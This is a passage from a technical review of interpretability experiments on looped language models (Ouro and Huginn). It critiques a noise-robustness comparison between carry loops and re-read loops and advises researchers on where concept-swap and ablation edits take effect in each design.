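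Olszowiec and colleagues attribute the collapse of the carry loops to noise erasing the prompt from the only place that stores it. This explanation is incomplete, because the noise affected only the last prompt token and the earlier tokens still held their own states. The last token may have lost the information it needed to attend to the relevant parts of the prompt. Its damaged keys and values could also have disturbed the tokens the model generated next.

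The comparison also favours re-read loops, because their training prepares them for random starting states. In a carry loop, the noise damages part of the embedded prompt. The equivalent test for a re-read loop would add noise to the encoded prompt at every iteration. Wang and Reid's tests show that Huginn depends heavily on this input, so it might do much worse on that test. The noise experiment shows where each design is vulnerable but doesn't establish that re-read loops are more robust in general.

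### Choosing where to intervene

To replace one concept with another in Ouro, a researcher should edit the middle layers of every remaining loop, using directions fitted for each loop. Editing one loop is enough for some concepts, but it is hard to predict which. To test whether the model's answer depends on a concept, the researcher should also remove it in the last loop, since later loops can undo an earlier removal. Removing several related directions helps show whether a single-direction test has missed something.

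In Huginn, edits to the state should cover the last one or two iterations before the output. In a 32-iteration run, these would be iterations 31 and 32, although Wang and Reid tested only 16-iteration runs. To change what the model computes over more iterations, the researcher should edit the encoded prompt and keep the edit in place until the end of the run.

These rules come from one pretrained model of each design. Wang and Reid repeated the experiments on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking and found much the same pattern: swaps succeeded in 35% of trials when they edited all three loops and in 17–28% when they edited only one. But that model started from the same weights, so this result tells us little about other carry loops.

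Comparing two checkpoints also can't show which of the many differences between Ouro and Huginn determines where an edit works. The evidence that Huginn depends on its repeated prompt is fairly direct, because Wang and Reid changed that input during the run. They have no comparable test of whether supervising the loop ends causes Ouro to reconstruct its answers. Huang and colleagues trained matched models with and without input injection. Repeating the swaps and ablations on those models would show whether injection alone changes how long an edit lasts.
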